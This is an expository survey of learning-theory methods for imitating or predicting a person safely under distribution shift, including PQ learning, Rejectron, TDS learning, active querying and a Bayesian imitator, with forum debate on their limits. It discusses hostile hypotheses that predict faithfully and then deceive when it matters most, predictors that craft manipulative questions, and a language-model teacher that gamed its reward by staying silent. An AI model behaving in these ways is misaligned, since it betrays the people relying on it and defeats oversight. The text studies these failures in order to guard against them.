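A system that predicts a person's answers to save them time gets no feedback on its predictions, but before predicting, it can compare the new questions with those the person has already answered. Goldwasser and colleagues built PQ learning on this comparison. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. It outputs a classifier that may reject an input instead of predicting the answer.

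With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of two rates must be at most ε:

- The error rate on Q is the probability that the classifier accepts a new input from Q and gets it wrong.
- The rejection rate on P is the probability that the classifier rejects a new input from P.

P and Q may differ in any way, so the guarantee needs no limit on the density ratio or the discrepancy. But it assumes that one rule in the hypothesis class correctly labels every input from both distributions.

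It may seem odd to limit rejections on P when the inputs in use come from Q. But if all the training rooms were between 18 and 22 degrees and all the new ones are at 30, a learner must either reject the new rooms or risk getting them all wrong. No learner can therefore guarantee few rejections on Q. The limit on P stops the learner from rejecting everything, and it also implies a limit on Q:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

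TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. To prove the bound, we produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with overall probability TV(P, Q). The classifier rejects the resulting input only if it rejects the original or we replaced the original. If half of the new rooms are at 30 degrees and the rest are like the old ones, the distance is 0.5, so a classifier that rejects 1% of the old rooms rejects at most 51% of the new ones.

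This bound can be much too high. In the earlier example, the training thermometers report only whole degrees and the new ones report only values halfway between them, such as 18.5. The distance is then 1, but a learner may still be able to accept nearly every new reading.

### Why the learner needs the test inputs

Suppose a person found some training rooms comfortable, some too cold and some too warm. If the comfortable temperatures form an interval, the answer is uncertain only in the two gaps between the comfortable readings and the nearest uncomfortable reading on each side. A learner that rejects temperatures in these gaps makes no errors and rejects few rooms from P, without using any test inputs.

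Suppose the person found all 10,000 training rooms uncomfortable, each at a different temperature. A narrow comfortable interval could still lie in any gap between neighbouring readings. If the learner rejects all the gaps, it rejects nearly every new room, even when the rooms come from P. If it accepts a gap without seeing the test inputs, all the new rooms may be in that gap, and the person may find them all comfortable.

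If the learner has 10,000 new temperatures in advance, it can count how many fall in each gap. It rejects any gap that contains more than 100 of them and predicts "uncomfortable" everywhere else. The comfortable interval contains no training reading, so it lies within a single gap, and the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1%. The learner rejects fewer than 100 gaps, because each rejected gap contains more than 100 of the 10,000 temperatures. A typical gap contains about one in 10,000 rooms from P, so the learner rejects roughly 1% of rooms from P.

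### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Choose a rule *h* that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Among the other rules that fit all the labelled examples, find the rule *c* that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which *c* and *h* differ, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use *h* on everything that remains.

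In the room example, *h* might be the interval from 17 to 23 degrees. The interval from 10 to 35 degrees also fits the training data. If half of the new rooms are at 30 degrees, the two intervals disagree on all of those rooms, so Rejectron rejects them.

The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule fits all the labelled examples, so it is always a candidate for *c*. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with *h* on those inputs, and the algorithm would not stop.

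Rejectron also never rejects a training input, because *c* and *h* agree on all of them. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The rejected region therefore depends on a limited number of rules. A region that simple is unlikely to contain none of the *n* training inputs unless it has a low probability under P. For VC dimension *d*, that probability is on the order of *d*/(*n*ε), ignoring logarithmic factors.

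To find *c*, Rejectron runs an ordinary learning algorithm on an artificial data set. This data set contains each training input *n* + 1 times, labelled with the answer *h* gives, and each remaining test input once, labelled with the opposite answer. A single disagreement with *h* on a training input therefore adds more errors than mistakes on all the test inputs together. The data set can be enormous, with more than three billion entries for 56,000 training examples.

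The rejected region is also specific to Q. In the room example, both intervals exclude 5 degrees, so the final classifier confidently predicts that a person would find such a room uncomfortable. Nothing in the training data supports this prediction, but the algorithm doesn't reject it because no test room was that cold. If the questions change again, someone has to rerun the algorithm on the new ones.

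### The number of examples

Errors on Q are on the order of ε and rejections on P are on the order of *d*/(*n*ε), so an ε of about √(*d*/*n*) balances them best. Ordinary PAC learning in the realizable setting achieves an error rate on the order of *d*/*n*. With a VC dimension of 10 and a target of 1%, learning with rejection therefore needs roughly 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the constants in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing an error rate of 1% on future inputs from Q takes about 60 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

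Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than √(*d*/*n*) for every class, up to a constant factor. An example shows why the bound is worse than when the test questions come from P. Suppose 100 rare questions each make up one in 10,000 training questions, and one familiar question makes up the rest. The test questions are drawn equally from the rare ones. The person says yes to one rare question and no to everything else. After 10,000 training questions, about 37 of the rare ones have not come up, and the one with the yes answer may be among them. If the learner predicts no for all 37, its error rate on Q may be 1%. If it rejects them all, its rejection rate on P is 0.37%. If the test questions came from P, it could always predict no, with an error rate of only 0.01%. More unlabelled questions would not help, because the learner would face the same choice even if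 it knew Q exactly.

In another paper, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this lower bound by changing what the learner has to minimize. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount α, and only the test inputs count. Their algorithm chooses its abstentions to minimize the worst total cost over all the rules that fit the training data. The expected cost per test input is at most

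α × TV(P, Q) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*.

For a VC dimension of 10, the second term falls below 1% at about 33,000 examples. But this bound applies only to the average over many possible samples. A bound that holds with high probability must again include a term that shrinks only as 1/√*n*. That term is proportional to α, so it is small if the penalty for abstaining is small.

The guarantees become much weaker if no rule is always right. Suppose the best rule is wrong on at most a share η of the inputs under each distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that both the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are below √(η/8), and that Rejectron comes close to this limit. If the best model of a person is wrong on one question in a thousand, the limit is about 1.1%. To guarantee that both rates are at most one in ten million, the best model could be wrong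 on at most one question in about 12 trillion.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. In the natural set, the other half were capitals. In the adversarial set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed.

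The experiments used the simplest version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that doesn't need labels to decide what to reject. It trains one model to tell training images from test images, and rejects whatever this model marks as clearly from the test set. A second model classifies the rest. On ordinary letters, the two classifiers tested had error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%. The results for the shifted sets appear only as curves, which show that a suitable rejection threshold rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors on the accepted test images.

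The comparison method, SelectiveNet, is a neural network that learns when to abstain using only the training data. It did very well on the natural set, where it rejected 46% of the images, almost all of them capitals, and had an error rate of 0.8%. On the adversarial set it rejected 24% and had an error rate of 77%. The 77% seems to count only the attacker's images, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters. A classifier without access to the test set cannot detect that one odd image appears in it thousands of times.

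The experiment supports the use of test inputs, but it doesn't test Rejectron itself. Simply separating training inputs from test inputs can also fail. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four points on a circle. Each rule predicts yes on one side of a straight line through the centre and no on the other. The training inputs are two opposite points, and the test inputs also include a second opposite pair. A learner should reject the second pair, because the training labels don't determine its labels. But every line through the centre puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no rule can separate one pair from the other. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by predicted label. Each part then contains one point from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate them.

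### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, however noisy. For many simple classes, no efficient algorithm for this is known. Klivans and others therefore introduced an apparently easier task, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS). A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ learner but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on Q. If P and Q are the same, it must accept with high probability, so it can't always reject.

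TDS learning is a coarse method for predicting a person because it accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If 5% of the new questions are about a flood, a PQ learner can reject those and answer the rest, while a TDS learner may reject every question. The first efficient TDS algorithms could reject a test set over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, with a total variation distance on the order of ε.

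We can turn any PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole test set whenever the PQ learner rejects too large a fraction of its inputs. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the converse: if a class has an efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution, it also has an efficient PQ learner.

The proof runs the TDS learner on samples from P and Q. If the learner accepts, we can use its classifier and reject nothing. If it rejects, the rejection shows that the two distributions differ, and we can use this to sort individual inputs. Suppose the learner takes *m* test inputs, accepts at least 99% of sets drawn from P, and accepts at most 98% of sets drawn from Q. If we start with a set from P and replace its inputs one at a time with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate must fall by at least one percentage point in total, so some single replacement must lower it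 by at least 1/*m* of a point. Placing an unknown input in that position gives us a test that distinguishes inputs from P and Q very slightly better than chance.

The next step is to combine many such weak tests into a strong one. The standard method, boosting, repeatedly changes the weights of the examples and trains again. This can fail here, because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted data and return a classifier that is accurate only for those weights. Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak tests to route inputs through a branching program, and run the TDS learner separately on the inputs that reach each branch. The program ends up dividing the inputs into three kinds of region:

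- Where the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses its classifier.
- Where almost all the inputs come from Q, the PQ learner rejects them, which adds few rejections on P.
- Where almost all the inputs come from P, the PQ learner can predict anything, because few test inputs will be affected.

The construction is efficient only in the sense that its running time is polynomial. The number of levels in the program grows as *m*², so a TDS learner that needs 1,000 inputs leads to a program with at least on the order of a million levels.

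### What the equivalence implies for halfspaces

The equivalence matters mostly because it shows that TDS learning is hard. Kalai and Kanade had already proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which a learner must almost completely avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms, while the data contain arbitrary noise of the other kind. Reliable learning is hard for some very simple classes, and TDS learning is therefore just as hard.

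For halfspaces, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary PAC learning of intersections of k halfspaces, where k is on the order of 1/ε. An intersection classifies an input as positive only if all k halfspaces contain it. Klivans and colleagues note that whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning these intersections is a long-standing open question even for k = 2. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, none exists when k grows polynomially with the number of features.

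The problem remains hard even if every input is some distance from the boundary, which usually makes halfspaces easier to learn. One example of such a halfspace is the rule of a person who approves a plan only if it meets every condition on a list. PQ learning for rules like this would give an efficient way to learn rules with several lists, where meeting any one list is enough. Learning those rules efficiently is another famous open problem in learning theory.

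These results concern computing time, and the number of examples needed is still polynomial. They also apply only to algorithms that must work for every training distribution.

### Asking for labels

Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this hardness if, before seeing the test set, it can ask for the correct answer to any input it chooses. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner asks about random points spread evenly in all directions. It reverses the sign of each point whose answer is no, then averages all the points. The result is a vector nearly perpendicular to the boundary, which gives an accurate estimate of where the boundary lies. The learner accepts only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty about its position cannot change the answer.

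If most training inputs are close to the boundary, the learner first stretches the space so that a reasonable share of them are farther from it. It classifies those, then repeats this on the rest until it would reject only a small share of inputs from P.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than PQ learning requires. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted prediction is correct, whatever the test inputs are, and the learner doesn't need to see them in advance. This is very close to what high-stakes prediction requires, but it holds only for a person whose answers follow a halfspace exactly.

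The queries are also a serious obstacle. With ten features and both ε and δ at 1%, the constants in the proof require about 11 million queries per round. The learner must be able to ask about any combination of features, however extreme, and many combinations may not correspond to a question a person could understand. Klivans and colleagues note that earlier work proved exponential lower bounds for the same guarantee when queries must stay within a limited region.

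### Assumptions about the training inputs

Algorithms can also avoid the hardness by making assumptions about P, while still allowing Q to be any distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, including halfspaces, when the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of yes-or-no features with every combination equally likely.

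*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more classes, including the rules with alternative lists above. For *s* lists and *d* yes-or-no features, the running time for a constant error rate falls from about *d* to the power √*s* to *d* to a power proportional to log² *s*. The algorithm first learns a classifier from the training data. Among the inputs that the classifier labels yes, it then searches for a simple polynomial that is much larger on average for the test inputs than for the training inputs. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, does the same for the inputs labelled no, and repeats until it finds no such polynomial.

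The bound also covers people who do not follow any rule exactly, but it is weak. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of the training questions and the learner may reject 1% of them, the training errors alone add 20 percentage points to the error rate the bound allows on Q. The assumption about P is also unrealistic for questions in ordinary language, where some combinations of features are more common than others.

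In November 2026, Stavropoulos addressed a different weakness in the usual TDS guarantee, which permits three times the error of the best rule when no rule is perfect, even if nothing has changed between training and use. Requiring a small shift multiaccuracy error instead reduces this to twice the best rule's error. Stavropoulos also showed that TDS learning requires an ordinary agnostic learner and a test of whether any rule in the class can tell the training and test distributions apart.

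### Imitating a sequence of decisions

A system that imitates a person may have to take many actions in a row, and each action affects which situation it faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to this case. The learner sees both the situations an expert faces and the actions the expert takes in a training environment, but only the situations in the test environment. For example, dashcam videos from a new city show where drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

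The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations and a small group of other policies that also fit them. It follows the first policy until any of the others would act differently, then stops or hands control to the expert. It chooses the others so that they rarely miss the first point where the first policy would depart from the expert. The size of the group depends on the permitted error rate but not on the length of the task. Applying Rejectron separately to every step would multiply the number of examples needed by the square of the number of steps.

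Goel, Pei and Wang tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations in each and a trained program as the expert. They measured how much handing over control closed the performance gap between the plain imitator and the expert. When the task was to swing up a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, the system closed 99.8% of the gap, and it handed over in only 2.4% of episodes in the training environment. In the other four tasks, it closed between 51% and 98% of the gap. Simpler rules for when to hand over did about as well in those four.

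SeqRejectron failed when the danger looked familiar. After a single shove at the start of a walking task, it closed none of the gap because the later situations resembled those in training. In one version of the game Space Invaders, it handed over control so late that the result was worse than if it had never handed over.

### Fixed answers, bulk inputs and rare questions

PQ learning assumes that the correct answers do not change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of detecting illegal images, where the method works only while the legal definition stays the same. If a person's views change, the test questions may still look exactly like the training questions, so the learner has no basis for rejecting them.

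The test inputs must also arrive in bulk. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that rejections can be useful even in hindsight, for instance if a website checks its images once a day and removes the offensive ones. A system that receives 100,000 questions a day could run a similar check every night. But a nightly check doesn't help if someone has already acted on a wrong answer and caused irreparable harm.

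A few test inputs may be enough to detect a harmful shift. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new classifiers to agree with a deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on the test inputs. If this is much easier than making them disagree on fresh inputs from P, the shift is probably harmful. Their method, the Detectron, outperformed earlier ones with as few as ten test inputs. Developers can use it to decide when to stop using a model, but it doesn't bound the model's errors on inputs it has already classified.

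Finally, the error rate on Q can still be as high as ε, and any of these errors may be catastrophic. At the √(*d*/*n*) rate with a VC dimension of 10, the earlier target of one error in ten million predictions requires about a quadrillion examples, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The remaining errors may also be the most dangerous. Rejectron rejects inputs only when a competing rule disagrees with *h* on a large enough share of the test set. If one of a day's 100,000 questions is about a flood, it makes up only 0.001% of the test set, so Rejectron may accept *h*'s prediction even if other rules that fit all the person's past answers contradict it.

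If we set ε so low that a single disputed question is enough for a rejection, and one rule in the class is always right, the system would make no errors on that day's questions. But Rejectron might then need up to 100,000 rounds, and for a VC dimension of 10, keeping the rejection rate on P near 1% would require roughly 100 million labelled answers. At one answer a day, the person would need about 270,000 years to give them.

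## Choosing which questions to ask the human who is being imitated

Labelling would take 270,000 years in that example because the questions are sampled at random and hardly any concern floods. In active learning, the learner chooses which questions the person answers, which can save a lot of work. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a program that had to separate newsgroup posts about baseball from those about hockey. With 30 labelled posts picked at random, it was 73% accurate. When it instead chose the posts it was least certain about, it was 81% accurate with 30 labels.

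Christiano's problem requires a worst-case guarantee, so a better average is not enough. Each day, the person can answer one of N = 100,000 questions, and Predict's total log loss exceeds GoodEnough's by at most R = 10 bits.

### A million bad days or a thousand

If the question to check each day is chosen at random, there can be as many as N × R = 1,000,000 bad days. One bit of excess loss can make a day bad, and on average only 1/N of that loss falls on the checked question.

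To see how the total can get so high, suppose the same questions come up every day and Predict matches GoodEnough on all but one of them. On that one, it gives the right answer a probability of only one half. Every day is bad, but random checks take 100,000 days on average to reach that question. The person's answer then corrects the error and adds one bit to Predict's loss, after which a similar error appears somewhere else. Ten such errors account for all ten bits and take a million days on average to find.

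A better choice of questions might lead to far fewer bad days, but Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000, the smaller of 2^R and N, because Predict could be averaging many equally likely models, each with one odd prediction of its own. With 1,024 models, the average never loses more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to any one of them, so it meets the assumption. If one model's odd prediction is correct, Predict gives that answer a probability of about 1/1,024, and every day is bad until the person answers that question. Nothing distinguishes that question in advance from the other 1,023, so finding it can take about 1,000 days.

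That is less than three years, compared with 2,700 years for random checks. Christiano wrote that he would be very happy with a limit of 2^R, or with any limit that does not depend on N.

### Asking about disagreements

Developers can reach roughly this limit if Predict contains an explicit list of hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 equally likely hypotheses each give definite answers, and one of them is right about the person. Every day, the system asks the person the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. As with the hundred experts in "knows what it knows" learning, each disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most 999 bad days. If every answer eliminates half the list, ten answers are enough to find the right hypothesis. Christiano notes that standard techniques give the same limit of 1,000 for hypotheses that output probabilities, if at least a thousandth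 of the total weight is on hypotheses that can compete with GoodEnough.

A neural network doesn't come with such a list. Its developers see a probability for each answer, which doesn't show whether the network has more to learn or the person is unpredictable. Suppose one of the questions asks the person to name a random number between 1 and 1,000. Predict loses about ten bits, but so does GoodEnough, and Predict learns nothing useful from the answer. A system that always asks about its least certain prediction might choose this question every day. The useful questions are those where Predict does much worse than GoodEnough, and Christiano saw no clear way to find them from Predict's output.

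One possible solution is to have Predict generate questions that it will answer badly. If it succeeds, the person's answers correct real errors. If it fails although such questions exist, it has made a wrong prediction about itself and can learn from that, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. This method still requires someone to judge whether Predict answered a question badly, which again requires knowing how well GoodEnough would have done.

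Christiano was willing to allow almost any help. He would let GoodEnough foresee which questions Predict would get wrong, and let the system train on questions it made up. He would even let Predict be a form of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, extended so that it can reason about itself. No real system could do this, but a solution for such a predictor would at least rule out a realistic proof of impossibility. He thought the problem might still be "thoroughly impossible".

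### Questions that form a tree

Christiano was especially interested in a harder version with one question for every string of up to 100 binary digits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions a day. The earlier example about prime numbers has this form. The string 100 stands for the question "How many of the primes begin with 100?", which the person can answer by adding the system's answers for 1000 and 1001.

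A wrong prediction can make the final total wrong even if nobody asks the question it concerns. If Predict can predict that it would give an absurd number for 100100, its prediction of the person's answer for 10010 already includes that number, and the error carries through to the total.

With this many questions, a limit of N × R bad days is useless, so only a limit that doesn't depend on N would help. Christiano found this version harder to state precisely and expected it to be much harder to solve. He wrote that if it has no solution, that would be a real challenge to his plan of answering hard questions by combining predicted answers to easier ones.

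### Hypotheses that wait

The adversarial errors that Christiano wanted a solution to withstand can persist through any amount of training. Suppose one hypothesis fits everything the person has said, and a second is the same except for an added rule such as "if event E happens, do something else". Both make the same predictions until E happens, so we can't use the person's earlier answers to distinguish them.

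*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to study a learner that halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit in its description. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the altered hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio stays the same until E happens. More training data help only because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex over time. The paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

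A system that searches for high rewards can exploit possibilities that hold only a millionth of the weight. In an experiment in the same paper, a language model was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive-sounding replies from a simulated student. A limit kept the teacher close to the original model, roughly by allowing only behaviour that this model would produce at least once in 22,000 conversations. The trained teacher often said nothing, since silence from both sides received a safe, neutral score. Real teachers probably respond with repeated silence less than once in 22,000 conversations, so the original model had not ruled out a simple behaviour that its data gave little reason to expect.

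The silent teacher was a side effect of the reward, but a hypothesis could also contain a planner that chooses when to deviate. Rohin Shah gave an extreme example in comments on the Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The hypothesis simulates an alien civilization that realizes it is in a simulation. The aliens predict accurately so that the learner keeps relying on them, then give a false answer when it matters most. Nobody has observed anything like this, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

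### When the question itself does harm

Asking the most disputed question lets a bad predictor influence what the person reads. Jessica Taylor raised this objection to Christiano's approach in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. Suppose one predictor is good and the others are arbitrarily bad. A bad predictor can make the system ask the person a strange question by disagreeing strongly with the good predictor about it. The question might be a long message designed to manipulate whoever reads it, in which case asking it would cause harm.

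A learner can produce strange questions without being hostile. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Lang and Baum trained a neural network to recognize handwritten characters by letting it create images for people to label. Many of the images were artificial mixtures of characters with no recognizable symbol. A learner that wrote its own questions in ordinary language might similarly produce gibberish.

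Invented questions work better when no human has to read them. Settles reports on a "robot scientist" that designed and carried out its own experiments on yeast. It spent a third as much on materials as it would have by always running the cheapest experiment.

Taylor's fix is to ask the person only about questions that come up naturally, and only when the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly about the current question. This is similar to "knows what it knows" learning. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions asked would grow not much faster than *n*.

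A bad predictor can still disagree only when a particular question comes up. But this gives it little influence, because a question that users would ask anyway is unlikely to harm the person who answers it. That may not hold if outsiders can send questions to the system, since a manipulative message could then arrive regardless of what the predictors output.

The repair also means the system cannot choose when to ask. The predictors might disagree during an emergency, when nobody can wait for an answer. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and ask the disputed ones in advance. The search for disputed questions has to be weak, so that it doesn't find ones that a bad predictor has designed. It should not look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of candidates. If it picks one of 1,000 likely questions, for example, the choice can carry at most ten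 bits of information from the predictors, which is far too little to compose a manipulative message.

*Reliable prediction* (GreaterWrong copy) suggests a similar precaution, drawing the questions from a realistic model of what people ask. Either precaution could miss a rare question on which the predictors disagree, and the system would then have to interrupt someone when that question arrives.

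### A Bayesian imitator that asks

Taylor proposed the scheme without a proof. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved guarantees for a similar method that also works when the person's behaviour is partly random. Their guarantees apply to a learner that has only one run, whereas earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake.

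The imitator begins with a finite or countable set of models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the person acts. At every step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the developers.
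2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and acts with these probabilities.
3. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose the top set contains two models of how a person will answer a question. One gives yes a probability of 90% and the other 60%. The imitator gives each answer with the lowest probability that either model assigns it, so it answers yes 60% of the time, answers no 10% of the time and asks the person the remaining 30% of the time. If both models say the person is equally likely to answer yes or no, the imitator never asks. The method therefore separates the learner's uncertainty about the person from randomness in the person's answers, while an opaque predictor's probabilities don't separate the two.

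Let *w* be the prior weight of the true model. The probability that this model stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/*w*. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person is to take it, because it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. It therefore never does anything that the person would never do.

An action can also happen because the imitator asks and the person chooses it. If the imitator asks with probability *q*, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + *q* times what it would be if the person were always in charge. These factors multiply over many steps, so the comparison is useful over a long run only if the imitator asks less and less. The main theorem limits the expected sum of *q*³ over all time to

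(|A|/α³)(24/*w* + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The imitator may therefore go on asking forever, but it must ask less and less often. For instance, *q* could fall as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, depending on the client. This gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations no longer appear to follow the right probabilities.

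The imitator queried the agent about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The theorem guarantees far less than this. The simulation used an α of 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of *q*³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of this length, so the bound gives no information about it.

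Another theorem states that events that are very unlikely under the person's control remain unlikely under the imitator's, but its bound on their probability is also weak. Suppose there are only ten equally likely models and two possible actions, and α is set to give a 1% chance of losing the true model. Over a million steps, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the person's control is less than one in a number with tens of millions of digits. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for things the person would never do.

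The guarantees assume that the set of models includes the true model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts. Developers must also choose an α below *w* without knowing *w*. The limit on *q*³ then grows as the fourth power of 1/*w*, so if the true model starts with a tenth as much weight, the limit is 10,000 times as high. Letting the person make every decision at first could raise the true model's weight a lot, but only if most wrong models make mistakes during that period.

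The imitator also has to interrupt the person whenever it is uncertain, the same drawback that Taylor identified. Cohen and colleagues mention a practical method by Hoque and others that leads to fewer interruptions. The imitator starts asking questions when its estimated error rises above a threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions in total but in fewer sessions.

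### Objections about the number of questions

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the result, Christiano questioned the number of queries required. Suppose there are M hypotheses about a person, only one of them right, and M decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis predicts something other than the right action. The learner can't tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask about all M. The number of questions then grows as 1/*w*, and Christiano thought *w* for a realistic model of a person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

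Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than this in the worst case, but considered that case very unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes almost immediately, and each observation might eliminate half of them. Later, the important quantity is the weight of the remaining hostile hypotheses relative to the true one. Cohen expected this ratio to be small because a hostile hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, which should make it more complex.

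Christiano replied that a program can be simpler than one of its own parts. For example, a short program might find the true model by searching for it. If models take a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than a hostile one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ hostile hypotheses at least as simple as the intended one, since adding useless bits to a short program produces variants of it.

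Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose number of questions depends directly on this ratio. It assumes that the hostile hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, that the true one has a weight of at least δ, and that the person's answers are not random. For a yes-or-no question, the system adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each answer. If the totals differ by more than ε, it gives the answer with the larger total, because the hostile hypotheses have too little weight to have changed which total is larger. It also answers without asking if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it asks the person.

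At first, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the system asks, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The number of questions is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If the hostile hypotheses have a weight of one in a thousand and the true one has a weight of one in a million, this is about 1,000 questions, most of them from the second term.

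Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and people who answer deterministically, and he expected a limit of about (ε/δ)² questions for people whose answers vary randomly. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case nobody could answer enough questions. He also worried that many such systems might stop and wait for human help at the same time.

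### Objections about real neural networks

The imitator must also track every plausible model, whereas training a neural network produces only one. Christiano pointed out that running ε/δ hypotheses would take about ε/δ times as much compute as running one. Evan Hubinger at first objected that the paper had assumed away inner alignment, the problem of a trained model pursuing the wrong goal. He withdrew the objection after Shah explained that the Bayesian learner represents the training process, which could still select a hostile model. But Hubinger still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways real training is not Bayesian.

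Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave very similarly, so they may all be wrong together. Vlad Mikulik raised the same concern about correlated errors, and Cohen agreed, claiming only a theoretical solution for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

Koen Holtman showed that a badly chosen α can cause the same failure even in the ideal case. With 10¹⁰ equally likely models and an α of 10⁻⁴, the top set contains only 10,000 models and probably excludes the true one. If all 10,000 output the action of killing the person at the same moment, the imitator detects no disagreement and doesn't ask. Cohen usually replied that wrong models eventually lose their weight, but that may happen only after the person has been killed. An α below 10⁻¹⁰ keeps every model in the set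 at the start, which fits the theorem's requirement that α be smaller than *w*.

### Later work

In 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommended this imitator as a reference for other AI systems, which would be penalized for straying far from what it might do. A system that obeys such a limit can't take an action that the person would never take, as long as the true model is in the top set. But the paper calls the imitator intractable and leaves open how to approximate it. It says a group of separately trained models may be a step forward, but expresses reluctance to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all relevant possibilities. Christiano's original problem, with a single opaque predictor, therefore remains unsolved.

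More practical methods have narrower aims. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the system starts with a copy of an expert's behaviour, asks the expert about selected situations over repeated episodes, and stops when it reaches a limit on queries or training steps. This limit controls the expert's workload, but a dangerous situation may first appear after the system has stopped asking questions.

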